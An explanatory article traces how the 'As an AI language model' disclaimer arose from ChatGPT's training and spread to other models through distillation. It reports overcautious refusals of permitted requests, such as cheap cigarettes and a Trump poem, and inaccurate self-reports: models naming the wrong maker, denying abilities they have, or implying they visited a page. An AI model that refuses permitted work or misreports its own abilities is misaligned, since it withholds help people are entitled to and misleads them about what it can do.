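# The "As an AI language model" disclaimer and how it spread from ChatGPT to other models

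## What the disclaimer says and the terms needed to follow its spread

"As an AI language model" is the opening of a stock sentence that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, produced very often in its first year. This kind of sentence is a self-disclaimer, a stock sentence in which a model identifies itself as an AI and therefore as lacking some ability, opinion or feeling. For example, when the editor of the magazine *Philosophy Now* asked ChatGPT in March 2023 for its opinion on whether an artificial intelligence can have conscious experience, the reply began "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" and then summarised the debate. Models from other developers soon produced the same stock sentence, and some of them named OpenAI as their maker.

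*Interview with a Chatbot* (Lewis, 2023) printed all thirteen of ChatGPT's answers unedited, and they give a fair idea of when the phrase appeared. Five answers begin with it, all responding to questions about ChatGPT itself or its views, such as whether it had a sister or what it thought of the trolley problem. The answers about the 1959 FA Cup Final and the best way to reach Buenos Aires don't include it. Neither does the answer about what coffee smells like, although a disclaimer would have been justified there because ChatGPT has no sense of smell.

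The disclaimer's wording varied. A common form in the early months was "as a large language model trained by OpenAI", which recurred so often that the interviewer in Brown Political Review's *An Inhuman Interview* replaced it with ellipses. *ChatGPT's Favorite Phrases*, a post by Sapling, which sells an AI-text detector, notes that the habit later declined. Other versions include "as an AI developed by OpenAI" and "as an AI, I". *ChatGPT and Bard Responses to Polarizing Questions* (2023) records "As an artificial intelligence language model" at the start of an answer about abortion.

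Even in 2023, most answers did not open with such a disclaimer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) tested several systems on 8,895 health queries and found this type of opening in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 4% of GPT-4's and 2% of Bing Copilot's. Models now differ widely. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models, looking for statements that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. The differences followed no clear pattern across model families or generations.

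### Three claims in one sentence

In December 2022 the editor of a Royal Statistical Society website asked ChatGPT to recommend a textbook. Tarran (2022), in *A chat with ChatGPT*, reproduces the apology he received: "as a large language model trained by OpenAI, I do not have access" to outside sources such as textbooks or academic papers. That sentence claims that ChatGPT is a large language model, that OpenAI trained it, and that it lacks access to those sources. When another developer's model repeats the sentence, the claim about OpenAI is false, but the other two may be true.

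| Claim | Words in the reply | When another developer's model repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind claim: what sort of thing is answering | "a large language model" | Stays true |
| Limits claim: what it cannot do or does not have | "I do not have access" | May be false, depending on the model and the product around it |
| Maker claim: who built it | "trained by OpenAI" | False |

The kind claim is true of any chatbot that runs on a language model, so it stays accurate when another such chatbot copies it. It also doesn't identify which chatbot is answering. Many self-disclaimers state only the chatbot's kind and limits. For example, "As an AI language model, I don't eat", another of the replies Lewis printed, names no company, so a rival's model could repeat it without misstating its origins.

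The limits claim varies in what it covers. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) collected replies in which ChatGPT says it lacks web browsing, current Canadian tax rates, personal information about the user, and emotions. Some of these limits come from the software around the model, which can change. In March 2023 ChatGPT could not open a web address, and Willison warned users who were pasting in links and asking for summaries (*ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, 2023). That autumn OpenAI announced live browsing (Lazzaro, *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose—again*, 2023), and in August 2024 Willison marked the earlier post as no longer accurate. According to OpenAI, web tools are now on by default for all of ChatGPT's models. If a model learned "I cannot browse the web" from ChatGPT's 2023 answers and now runs in a product with a search tool, it will deny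 an ability it has.

ChatGPT's statements about its own limits were never reliable. An OpenAI help page advises users whose ChatGPT denies being able to search the web. Some of those denials may be correct, since the page also mentions usage limits and administrators who have not enabled search. Models also sometimes imply abilities they lack. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logged programming chats with OpenAI's models and found 221 in which the user seemed to expect the model to read something online. About a quarter contained an explicit statement that it could not. In some of the others, the model replied as though it had visited the page. One user asked the model to compare two files behind Google Drive links, and it requested them as attachments. When the user asked how to attach them, it replied that it was "unable to directly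 receive or process file uploads".

Disclaimers about feelings are harder to judge because nobody can check them against a product's settings. Kristina Šekrst, a researcher at the University of Zagreb, argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) that if training produced both, a model's denial of consciousness is no better evidence than an affirmation would be. Šekrst's reason is that developers select among written answers, and no one involved can inspect the state that the answer describes. If that is right, the disclaimer was already weak evidence when ChatGPT produced it, and a second model's repetition adds no further evidence.

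A model from another company that names OpenAI as its maker is clearly wrong. This is an example of misidentification, in which a model describing itself names the wrong developer or the wrong model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes several forms, including a model answering "I was created by OpenAI" or giving a link to OpenAI's programming interface instead of its own developer's. A well-known case in 2023 involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the tests in *STEMMA* (2026), models that misnamed their developer mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

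### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and the disclaimer can enter at more than one of them. In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. Given "The capital of France is", the network should learn to assign most of the probability to "Paris". *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's GPT-4 as pretrained to predict the next token.

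Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. If it receives a question, it may well produce another question, because questions often follow one another in the text it learned from.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. For example, the prompt "Do you have a sister?" might be paired with a polite reply that begins "As an AI language model". These collections are tiny compared with the pretraining data. The Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data for its OLMo 2 model, used about 4 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 0.65 billion for supervised fine-tuning.

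Because of that openness, Šekrst could count the phrase "as an AI language model" at each stage. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a pretraining collection that predates the wide availability of chatbot transcripts. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection that approximates OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning examples.

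Šekrst gave the smallest version of OLMo 2 the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability of six possible next words. In the base model, "access" had a probability of 96% and "feelings" about 0.1%. After supervised fine-tuning, "feelings" had risen to 25%, level with "access". The finished model, which OpenAI did not help build, answered a question about consciousness with "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness in the human sense."

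Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Human raters follow written guidelines to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters regularly prefer a reply that disclaims any opinion on abortion to one that takes a side, the chatbot will disclaim more often. OLMo 2's developers used a simpler, related method that learns from the same kind of comparison without a reward model. Šekrst found that this step halved the share of answers in which the model claimed to have an inner life when asked directly, from 25.2% to 12.4%.

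A system prompt is text that whoever runs the chatbot places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, such as "You are Nova, an assistant built by Acme. You can search the web." A small change to it can alter what a model will attempt, without any training. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions each, first with no tools attached and then with a related tool that the question did not require. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite identified an anemometer with no tools attached, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding one sentence to the system prompt raised that model's score with tools attached from 23.4% to 64.4%. The false limits claim came from the setting, since the same model had answered the same question without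 the tool.

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) describes a fuller version in which the student also learns from the teacher's degrees of confidence, such as an 85% chance that a picture shows a motorcycle and a 12% chance that it shows an e-bike. Developers who copy a chatbot from outside generally work with its text. They might send it ten thousand questions, save the answers, and fine-tune their own model on the pairs, much as the makers of Alpaca and Vicuna did in 2023 with outputs from OpenAI's models. This is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model instead of a person. An inherited artifact is a habit that the student picks up this way without its own developer having chosen it.

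### Where an answer to "who made you?" comes from

None of these stages gives a model a record of how it was made. When a user asks "who made you?", the model generates a likely continuation, as it does for any other prompt, based on its training and the preceding text. If the system prompt mentions Acme, the answer will probably be Acme. Otherwise, the answer depends on what the fine-tuning examples contained about the model's identity or, if they contained nothing, on what is associated with chatbots in the pretraining text.

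OpenAI's own models have given wrong answers about themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* reports that when GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was asked for its full name and the model it was trained on, it replied that it was John Doe, trained on Google's BERT. ChatGPT named its maker correctly but got its training method wrong. In an interview published by Brown Political Review, it described its training as "masked language modeling", which means filling in missing words. BERT was trained that way, whereas GPT models are trained to predict what comes next.

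Willison (2023), in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, called it a common mistake to ask AI systems about themselves. His example was the false idea that Google had trained its Bard chatbot on Gmail. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT cannot reliably tell whether it wrote a given text and may make up an answer.

The formatting of a conversation affects how a model describes itself. Chat products wrap each message in a chat template, a set of hidden markers that show whose turn it is. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave eight small open models prompts that invited them to describe themselves, with and without the template. Disclaimers appeared in 53% of answers with the template, 36% of answers without it, and 12% of answers from the corresponding base models.

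ChatGPT's disclaimer can reach another company's model by two routes. One is distillation, in which a developer deliberately collects ChatGPT's answers and trains a model on them. The other is the web route, in which people publish ChatGPT's answers with the disclaimer still in place, and developers accidentally include it when they later gather those pages for pretraining. Know Your Meme's *As an AI Language Model* documents people publishing such answers as Amazon reviews in April 2023.

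## How ChatGPT's training produced the disclaimer

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its launch post acknowledged that the model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, "such as restating that it's a language model trained by OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI attributed this to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score well with the reward model in ways that people don't want.

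That explains why ChatGPT overused the phrase, but not who first wrote it. No public source shows OpenAI telling anyone to use the words "As an AI language model", so the origin of the exact wording has to be inferred. There is better evidence for the rest of the process, starting with the rules developers were writing at the time.

### Rules against posing as human

A base model learns from text written by people, who have bodies, families and opinions, so a chatbot built on one will readily claim to have them too. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published rules against such claims in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, five of which concern what it may claim about itself.

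| Rule | What Sparrow must not do | Harm the rule addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No body | Pretend to have a body or to be able to move in one | Overreliance or unsafe use |
| No relationships | Build a relationship with the user | Overreliance or unsafe use |
| No opinions or emotions | Claim preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs | Overreliance or unsafe use |
| Not human | Pretend to have a human identity or life history, such as a birthplace or a family | Overreliance or unsafe use |
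| No real-world action | Claim to have done something outside the conversation, such as sending an email | Misinformation |

Each of the five rules forbids a kind of claim without supplying a sentence to use instead. A model can usually obey them all by answering the question without mentioning itself, but some questions make that impossible. In a sample that DeepMind (2022) published, a user asked Sparrow whether it would go to space, and it replied, "No, I'm not a person. I'm a computer program, so I can't go anywhere!" This is a self-disclaimer, but the question required one, and the wording is specific to what the user asked.

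To train Sparrow to follow the rules, Glaese and colleagues gave each participant a single rule and asked them to get the chatbot to break it in conversation. The participant then marked whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train a rule reward model, which estimates how likely an answer is to break a given rule. Separately, raters picked the best of several answers, and the researchers used their choices to train a second reward model that predicts which answers people prefer overall. They then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to score well on both. The finished system broke the rule in 8% of the conversations designed to provoke it, while the original model did so about three times as often.

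The two sets of judgements could conflict. Glaese and colleagues note that many of the people choosing the best answer had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking answers without realising it.

In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude chatbot that drew partly on Sparrow's rules. One of its principles is to choose the response least likely to imply that the model has feelings, opinions or a human life history. In Anthropic's method, a model uses such principles to compare answers, work that human raters did for Sparrow. This principle also describes what to avoid without prescribing the wording.

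### What OpenAI told its reviewers

OpenAI's launch post describes a simpler scheme than DeepMind's. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these conversations with examples from InstructGPT, its earlier model for following instructions. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. It repeated this process several times.

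The model-written suggestions may help explain why the disclaimer's wording was so uniform. Dozens of people writing their own honest replies on behalf of an AI would probably word them differently. But if a model suggested one wording and trainers kept accepting it, that wording would become more common in the training data, and then in the next set of suggestions. OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened.

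A written template would have had the same effect, and a system prompt might have too. Conitzer and Leben reproduce a system prompt that ChatGPT output in December 2023, which describes it as "a large language model trained by OpenAI". The early disclaimers used the same words. However, this prompt dates from a year after ChatGPT's launch, and a model can reproduce its own prompt inaccurately.

OpenAI said more about its instructions to reviewers in February 2023, after critics accused ChatGPT of political bias. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that the model generalises from reviewers' ratings to new prompts. Some of the guidance for reviewers covers specific kinds of request, such as requests for illegal content. Other guidance is broad, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI also held weekly meetings with the reviewers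 to answer questions and clarify the guidance.

Alongside the post, OpenAI released the part of its guidelines on political and controversial subjects. The document is dated July 2022, four months before the launch, and OpenAI updated it that December, according to Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* quotes the main instructions. When asked about a controversial topic, the assistant should offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements. It should break a loaded question into simpler factual ones where it can. It shouldn't side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad.

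These instructions show that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to voice opinions. A reviewer or a model could easily meet that requirement with "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions", but none of the instructions that The Verge and Kopytoff report requires that wording. The stock refusal that Kopytoff quotes, for requests such as pornography, is "I can't answer that", with no mention of AI. One instruction even discourages caveats. If a user wants an argument for using more fossil fuels, the assistant should provide it "without qualifiers". OpenAI may have had further guidance on self-description that it did not release.

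The publication didn't satisfy everyone who had complained about the disclaimers. In *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, Boucher (2023) was frustrated that OpenAI wrote about its intentions and progress when he wanted to know its methods.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Reward models usually turn raters' choices into scores by a standard formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain the disclaimer, and choose the version with the disclaimer 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to score that version about 0.4 points higher.

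Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. In the standard version, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of using the disclaimer by e^(0.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 55-fold, so a model that began by using the disclaimer in 10% of such answers would end up using it in about 86%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones, but the same formula applies to any small, consistent preference.

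Raters can easily miss overuse of the disclaimer because they see one conversation at a time, and a single disclaimer looks harmless, perhaps even conscientious. The overuse only becomes apparent when someone reads many answers in a row. In their work on social bias, Glaese and colleagues similarly distinguish between harms that are visible in a single answer and harms that depend on a model's overall behaviour. They warn that their rules address only the first kind.

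Cautious behaviour can also spread to questions where it makes no sense. Sparrow's starting model used a hand-written prompt that encouraged it to decline some questions. Glaese and colleagues gave it BBQ, a test with short passages and questions about people from different social groups. Some of the passages plainly contain the answer, but the model declined every question, so they had to show it worked examples before they could measure anything. Reinforcement learning then made Sparrow less likely to answer "I don't know", and its accuracy on questions where that was the correct answer fell from 87% to 65%. Training can therefore make a stock response too common or too rare, depending on what it rewards.

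The same thing seems to have happened with ChatGPT's refusals. In *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump*, Albergotti (2023) reported that OpenAI researchers had noticed a category of requests that ChatGPT refused but should have answered. In the best-known case, ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but wrote one about Joe Biden's. Albergotti's sources said OpenAI had never created a rule or any training to avoid Trump. He suggested that trainers had marked down inflammatory answers, and that the model had come to associate Trump's name with such answers.

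His sources were unnamed people at the company under criticism, so their account deserves some caution. But it agrees with other evidence. The Verge mentions complaints that ChatGPT had refused to argue for fossil fuels, the same request that OpenAI told reviewers to accept in its guidelines. The guidelines present it as a user's request, so OpenAI may have added the example because the model was getting it wrong.

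*GPT-4 Technical Report* gives an example of the disclaimer. OpenAI asked an early version of GPT-4 where to find cheap cigarettes, a legal and harmless question for an adult. The answer began "As an AI model developed by OpenAI, I am programmed to not provide information" on obtaining illegal or harmful products. OpenAI presents this as a mistake and attributes such mistakes to vague instructions to human labellers, which made the model refuse innocent requests or resort to "excessively hedging".

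The word "programmed" is also misleading. OpenAI stressed in its February 2023 post that its models learn their behaviour from data and are not explicitly programmed. A user who read "I am programmed to not provide information" could reasonably conclude that an engineer had written a rule about cigarettes. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator whom Albergotti interviewed, thought ChatGPT's disclaimers looked "hard coded" by OpenAI's engineers. They were more likely a learned habit, since their wording varied and the model used them where OpenAI wanted a plain answer.

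### Whether the disclaimer did any good

The best argument for the disclaimer is its honesty. Many of ChatGPT's first users had never spoken to a fluent chatbot, and OpenAI warned at launch that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Users who remember that they are talking to software may check its answers more carefully. DeepMind had a similar reason for the Sparrow rules, since it worried that people who treat a system as human will rely on it too much.

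There is less evidence that such rules reduce trust in practice. Participants rated Sparrow, which had learned not to pose as human, trustworthy or very trustworthy in about 69% of open-ended conversations, compared with 54% for the starting model without web search. Sparrow also showed participants its sources, which probably accounts for some of the difference, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the identity rules. Its answers were also more often correct, so the higher trust was partly deserved.

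One argument against the disclaimer is that it is repetitive. Users may learn something the first time they read that ChatGPT is a language model, but by the tenth time they have probably stopped reading the disclaimer, and they may skip an important limitation along with the unimportant ones.

The sentence can also be false. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that training ChatGPT to be more cautious led it to decline questions it could answer correctly. The post also said that example answers written by people can mislead the model, because the right answer depends on the model's knowledge and the writer can only go by their own. The same applies to claims of incapacity. A trainer who writes "I can't help with that calculation" teaches the model to produce that sentence whether or not it can do the calculation.

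The disclaimer about opinions could also lead users to trust a slanted answer. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *ChatGPT Poems and Secrets* (2022) describes how ChatGPT avoided giving opinions when the writer asked for them directly. But when given a neutral request for a poem about the estate tax, it wrote five stanzas ending with a call for the wealthy to "pay their fair share". A user who had just read that ChatGPT has no opinions might have assumed the poem was neutral too. A model's answers can lean to one side whether or not it has opinions in any deeper sense.

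On balance, honesty is a good reason for a chatbot to say what it is when someone asks or seems confused, but a weak reason to open answers about trolley problems or cigarettes with a stock disclaimer.

### How the phrase declined

OpenAI began correcting some of this behaviour with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It added rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that grade answers during training. Each grader receives an answer, a rubric written by a person and usually the user's prompt. It then classifies the answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style ("evasive or rambling"), a harmful answer or a safe one. This let OpenAI reward refusals of harmful requests and real answers to harmless ones. After this and other changes, GPT-4 answered the question about cheap cigarettes by listing places to buy them. It still warned about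 smoking but no longer mentioned being an AI.

The disclaimer did not disappear, however. When OpenAI asked the improved model how to make a bomb, the refusal began "My purpose as an AI language model is to assist", and the report presents this refusal as a success. In another approved refusal, to a question about making a dangerous chemical, the model apologised and declined without describing itself. OpenAI apparently accepted the phrase in refusals but did not require it.

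OpenAI first published rules on disclaimers in May 2024, in the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says any disclaimer on a medical, legal or financial question should be concise. The model should state its limitations clearly and recommend a professional where appropriate. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The ideal answer explains the usual cause, suggests standing up slowly, and advises seeing a doctor if the symptoms are frequent or severe. None of the ideal answers in the post, including this one and the one-sentence refusal to help a would-be shoplifter ("I can't help with that"), mentions that an AI is answering.

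The same post notes that ChatGPT displays a notice asking users to check important facts, regardless of what the model writes. This notice serves part of the disclaimer's purpose without lengthening every answer.

The first edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) can't have started the decline, though. It states that OpenAI had not yet used the text in training, although parts of it drew on documents the company had already used for RLHF. It is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted by then than of what changed the model.

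Later editions continue in the same direction. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks the assistant to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction, which keeps the useful part of the limits claim and ties it to a particular request. Its sample refusal is "Sorry, I can't help with that." The October 2025 edition keeps this requirement and adds a commitment that people should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI meets this commitment mainly by publishing the document, so users no longer depend on the chatbot's account of its own rules.

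OpenAI's policy on opinions has changed less than ChatGPT's wording has. The 2022 guidelines called for describing several viewpoints, and the 2024 edition called for an objective point of view. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes the February 2025 update as an attempt to let ChatGPT discuss more controversial subjects while staying neutral and presenting multiple perspectives. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* also calls for ChatGPT to be objective by default and to help users explore different views. The disclaimer declined while this policy remained, which suggests that it was one way of following the policy and that OpenAI later found others.

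*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes objectivity and truthfulness as defaults that only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can change, whereas tone and style can shift with context. In one example, similar to the cigarette case from three years earlier, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first insists on an ethical justification. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations.

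Models still don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules in 79% of cases on average. OpenAI's models were comparatively good at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals. GPT-4.1 did worse on medical, legal and financial advice, where the rules in the 2024 post include short disclaimers.

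There is little data on how the phrase's frequency changed over time. Sapling says it became less common but gives no count. The 2023 study of health queries found that GPT-4's answers opened with it less often than ChatGPT's did. That is consistent with a decline from one model to the next, but the study covers only one subject in one year.

Better data is available from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat transcripts. Its released logs run from April 2023 to July 2025 and, according to *Worth the Wait* (2026), cover several generations of models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini and o1. Anyone could count how often the phrase appears in them each month, but no such count appears to have been published. The count would probably miss many refusals, because the public release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. A monthly average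 would also mix changes in the models with changes in which models people chose, but counting each model separately would avoid this.

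## How fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers copies the disclaimer

Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, researchers outside OpenAI were building chatbots by fine-tuning a base model, usually LLaMA, on answers from OpenAI's models. Meta had released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. The method cost a few hundred dollars and produced chatbots that followed instructions far better than LLaMA did. It also trained them to reproduce the OpenAI models' answers verbatim, including any disclaimers.

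### The 2023 recipe

In March 2023, a Stanford group set the pattern for fine-tuning on another model's answers with *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They gave an OpenAI model examples from 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written, and prompted it to generate more. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then used this data to fine-tune a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The fine-tuning took three hours and cost less than $100.

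The OpenAI model that wrote Alpaca's data was text-davinci-003, not ChatGPT. Both belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, and people often confused them. For example, the technology news site The Decoder refers to the data as "ChatGPT examples". But fine-tuning on a model's answers can only pass on that model's habits, and text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT had different habits. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca, like text-davinci-003, typically gave shorter answers than ChatGPT.

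Vicuna, which followed on 30 March, did learn from ChatGPT. Its data came from ShareGPT, which *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) describes as a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations. LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, describes the method in *Vicuna* (2023). It collected about 70,000 of these conversations, removed some inappropriate or low-quality ones, split the long ones into segments, and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result for about $300. The examples were whole conversations, unlike Alpaca's single questions and answers, and LMSYS said its dataset was 40 times the size of Alpaca's.

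Some descriptions of Vicuna say it was fine-tuned on 125,000 conversations instead of 70,000. Both figures are correct, but for different versions. The larger one comes from the documentation for *FastChat*, LMSYS's software for training and running Vicuna, and applies to later models built on Llama 2, LLaMA's successor.

LMSYS attributes the conversations to ChatGPT without naming a model version. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at launch, and OpenAI added GPT-4 for paying users only about two weeks before Vicuna appeared, so GPT-3.5 almost certainly wrote most of the first dataset. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a chatbot on a similar collection of about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, of which GPT-4 had written about 6,000 and GPT-3.5 the rest.

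| Training set | Size | OpenAI model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 instructions with answers | text-davinci-003 |
| Vicuna, first version | About 70,000 conversations | ChatGPT, almost certainly GPT-3.5 for the most part |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 versions | About 125,000 conversations | ChatGPT; LMSYS gives no breakdown by model |
| OpenChat | About 70,000 conversations | GPT-3.5, with about 6,000 from GPT-4 |

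LMSYS did not release its dataset, so outsiders can't count the disclaimers in it, but there are signs that ShareGPT conversations contained many. An anonymous user reportedly collected another copy, which grew from about 52,000 conversations to about 90,000. *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, on the model and data sharing site Hugging Face, advises anyone training on this copy to filter it first because it may contain "canned responses". In the Hugging Face discussion *sharegpt dataset*, winglian asked for a version of Vicuna trained on an edited copy with fewer "as an AI model" replies. LMSYS acknowledged that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately, and later cleaned its data and added examples about Vicuna's identity.

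### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers has a simple objective. Call the prompt x and the teacher's answer y, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. At each position, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the part of the answer that comes before. The training software takes the probability of the token that the teacher actually used and adds up the logarithms:

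log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training makes this sum as large as possible across all the examples. In practice, developers reverse the sign and minimise the result, which they call the loss. The teacher's token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if the student gives it 1%. LMSYS computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned to write ChatGPT's replies but not the users' questions.

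Every token in the answer counts toward the loss in the same way, whether it is "OpenAI" in "trained by OpenAI" or the key word in a chemistry answer. Nothing in the formula marks "trained by OpenAI" as false for the student. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism, that the method gives poor answers the same weight as good ones.

Minimising the loss also makes the student match how often the teacher uses a phrase. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, the teacher opens a fraction q of its answers with the disclaimer, and the student gives that opening a probability of p. The average loss from the choice of opening is

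−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only when p = q. Lowering p increases the loss on answers that contain the disclaimer, while raising p increases the loss on answers that don't. Likewise, the average loss over whole answers is lowest when the student's probability for every possible answer equals the teacher's.

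The reinforcement learning that OpenAI used can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-universal habit. Imitation only trains a model to use the disclaimer as often as it appears in the training data, but that rate already reflects ChatGPT's reinforcement learning. A developer who fine-tunes on ChatGPT's answers therefore gets the overused disclaimer without hiring raters or training a reward model.

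### An invented example

The match applies separately to each kind of question, so the student learns when to use the phrase as well as how to word it. In a made-up example, a developer collects 10,000 answers from ChatGPT, and 200 of them (2%) open with the disclaimer. Of the prompts, 200 ask for an opinion, and 160 of the answers to those (80%) open with the disclaimer. Among the answers to the other 9,800 prompts, only 40 (about 0.4%) do.

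One possible student gives the disclaimer a 2% chance whatever the question. Over the 10,000 answers, its choice of opening adds about 980 to the loss. Another student gives the disclaimer an 80% chance after a request for an opinion and a 0.4% chance otherwise, which adds only about 360. Most of the difference comes from the 200 opinion questions, where the first student's 2% is far too low. Training pushes the student towards the lower loss as long as it can distinguish requests for opinions from other prompts, which a model trained on much of the web usually can.

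The student learns the rest of the sentence in the same way. If the teacher follows "As an AI language model" with "I don't have personal opinions" on political questions and "I don't have access to real-time information" on weather questions, the student's loss is lowest when it does the same.

Real training only approximates this. The student matches the disclaimer rate in the answers its developer collected, which may differ from the teacher's usual rate. ShareGPT users chose which conversations to publish, and they may have skipped dull refusals or shared funny ones. The student will also get questions unlike any in its training data, and it may treat a question as a request for an opinion when it only sounds like one.

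The software that runs the finished model can also change how often the disclaimer appears. Some developers set it to always choose the most probable token. In the invented example, the disclaimer would then open every answer to an opinion question, instead of 80% of them, and almost no other answers.

Wang and colleagues used a student model's sensitivity to context by labelling each training conversation with the model that wrote it, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They gave the GPT-4 conversations more weight, and always supplied the GPT-4 label when the finished model answered users. The model's average win rate across three tests was 77.3%, compared with 54.4% for a Vicuna model of the same size built on the same base. The researchers did not measure disclaimers, but the label probably reduced them in the student, because the 2023 study of health queries found that GPT-4 opened fewer answers with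 one than ChatGPT did.

### What the student takes from ChatGPT

We can predict from the objective that a student will copy its teacher's habits, but not how much training this takes or what else the student will learn. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested both in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an earlier study comparing ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

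In blind comparisons on 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Gudibande and colleagues then measured how closely the students' style matched ChatGPT's. ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they also compared its answers with a second set of its answers to the same prompts. The scores for that second set are roughly the best a copy could get.

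| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap score | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

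Much of the change came within the first 20 million tokens. Gudibande and colleagues did not count disclaimers, but their figures for lists and summaries are the most relevant, because ChatGPT also uses these features in only some answers. The figures are only partial evidence that a student learned when to use them. A student that put a list in every answer would score 100% on the list measure, because it leaves out prompts for which ChatGPT did not use one.

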